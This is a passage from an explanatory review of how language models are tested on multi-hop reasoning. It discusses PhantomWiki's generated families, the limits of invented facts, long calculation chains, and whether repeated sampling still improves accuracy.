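The records are complete because the fictional world contains nothing beyond them. If Prolog finds two brothers for David, he has exactly two, whereas a real family record might omit one. The tester still has to define terms such as "nephew", which means only a sibling's son in PhantomWiki but can also mean the son of a spouse's sibling in everyday English.

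Many questions have several right answers, so Gong and colleagues scored models with F1, which penalizes both wrong and missing names. In worlds of 50 people, GPT-4o scored 27.2 out of 100 when it answered directly and 50.7 when it reasoned step by step. With 500 people, the scores fell to 16.8 and 41.0. All the models answered the easiest questions nearly perfectly when they had every article in the prompt, and they did worse as the questions took more steps. These models are now old, but anyone can generate new worlds to test newer ones.

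A model has no earlier beliefs about characters invented for a test, so questions about them can't show whether it knows that Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*. They also can't reveal a shared error from the training data, such as confusing Mary with Percy. *Composition Collapse* left its invented families out of the main analysis for this reason.

Invented facts can also make a model look worse than it is. Balesni and colleagues warn of false successes from memory and false failures from artificial set-ups. If they had tested only pairs of invented facts, they might have concluded that the models couldn't combine facts at all without writing out the steps. Generated worlds are therefore best for testing whether a model can find and combine facts in a text, but testing what it knows still requires real questions.

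### Hops that are calculations

Some researchers use the word "hop" for any step of reasoning. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on seven tasks, including long multiplication, counting objects, and working out whether something is odd or even after a series of actions. The number of steps in a task can grow to 50 or more, but each step requires the same skill.

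Accuracy fell sharply as the number of steps increased. Most errors in each task were of one or two kinds. On the odd-or-even problems with 50 actions, 78.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors came from recalling the wrong name. Li and colleagues traced such mistakes to particular parts of the model that strengthened the wrong answer. Switching off one of these parts at the right moment raised the model's average accuracy from 41.7% to 61.3%, but this required a detector that was given the location of every error. With a practical detector, accuracy rose by 6.8 points.

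The prompt contains all the information needed for these problems, and a program can compute every step. The results show that models lose track in long calculations, but they don't show how often a model would fail on a four-hop question about history. In a factual chain, each hop can require a different fact, so a model that lacks one of them can fail on a question with only two hops.

### Repeated sampling on facts and mathematics

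In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) tested whether sampling several answers still helps newer models. On HotpotQA, drawing 20 samples instead of one raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. On the MATH-500 competition problems, 15 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 1.6 points, from 98% to 99.6%. Loo concludes that the gains no longer justify the cost, which rises almost in proportion to the number of samples.

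The two gains aren't comparable, because they come from different models. The HotpotQA test used 250 questions, so a gain of 0.4 points is one question and could easily be due to chance. The MATH-500 gain is small only because the model had little room to improve. Its error rate fell from 2% to 0.4%, so sampling removed four-fifths of the errors, at about 15 times the cost.

Loo also had a second model read the samples and pick the most consistent answer, instead of taking an ordinary vote, and another model graded that answer. On MATH-500, Flash-Lite's accuracy declined slightly beyond 15 samples, which Loo attributes to wrong answers among the extra samples. In an ordinary vote, more samples should make Flash-Lite's most common answer more likely to win, so the decline may instead come from the model that picked the answer, or from chance.

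The HotpotQA result has several possible explanations. Loo thinks Flash-Lite was already close to the highest score it could reach. It may also have repeated factual mistakes in every sample, like the model that confuses the Shelleys, or the answer key may have been wrong on some of the questions it missed. To tell these apart, a tester would have to count how often the samples agreed on a wrong answer, then check those answers against the records.
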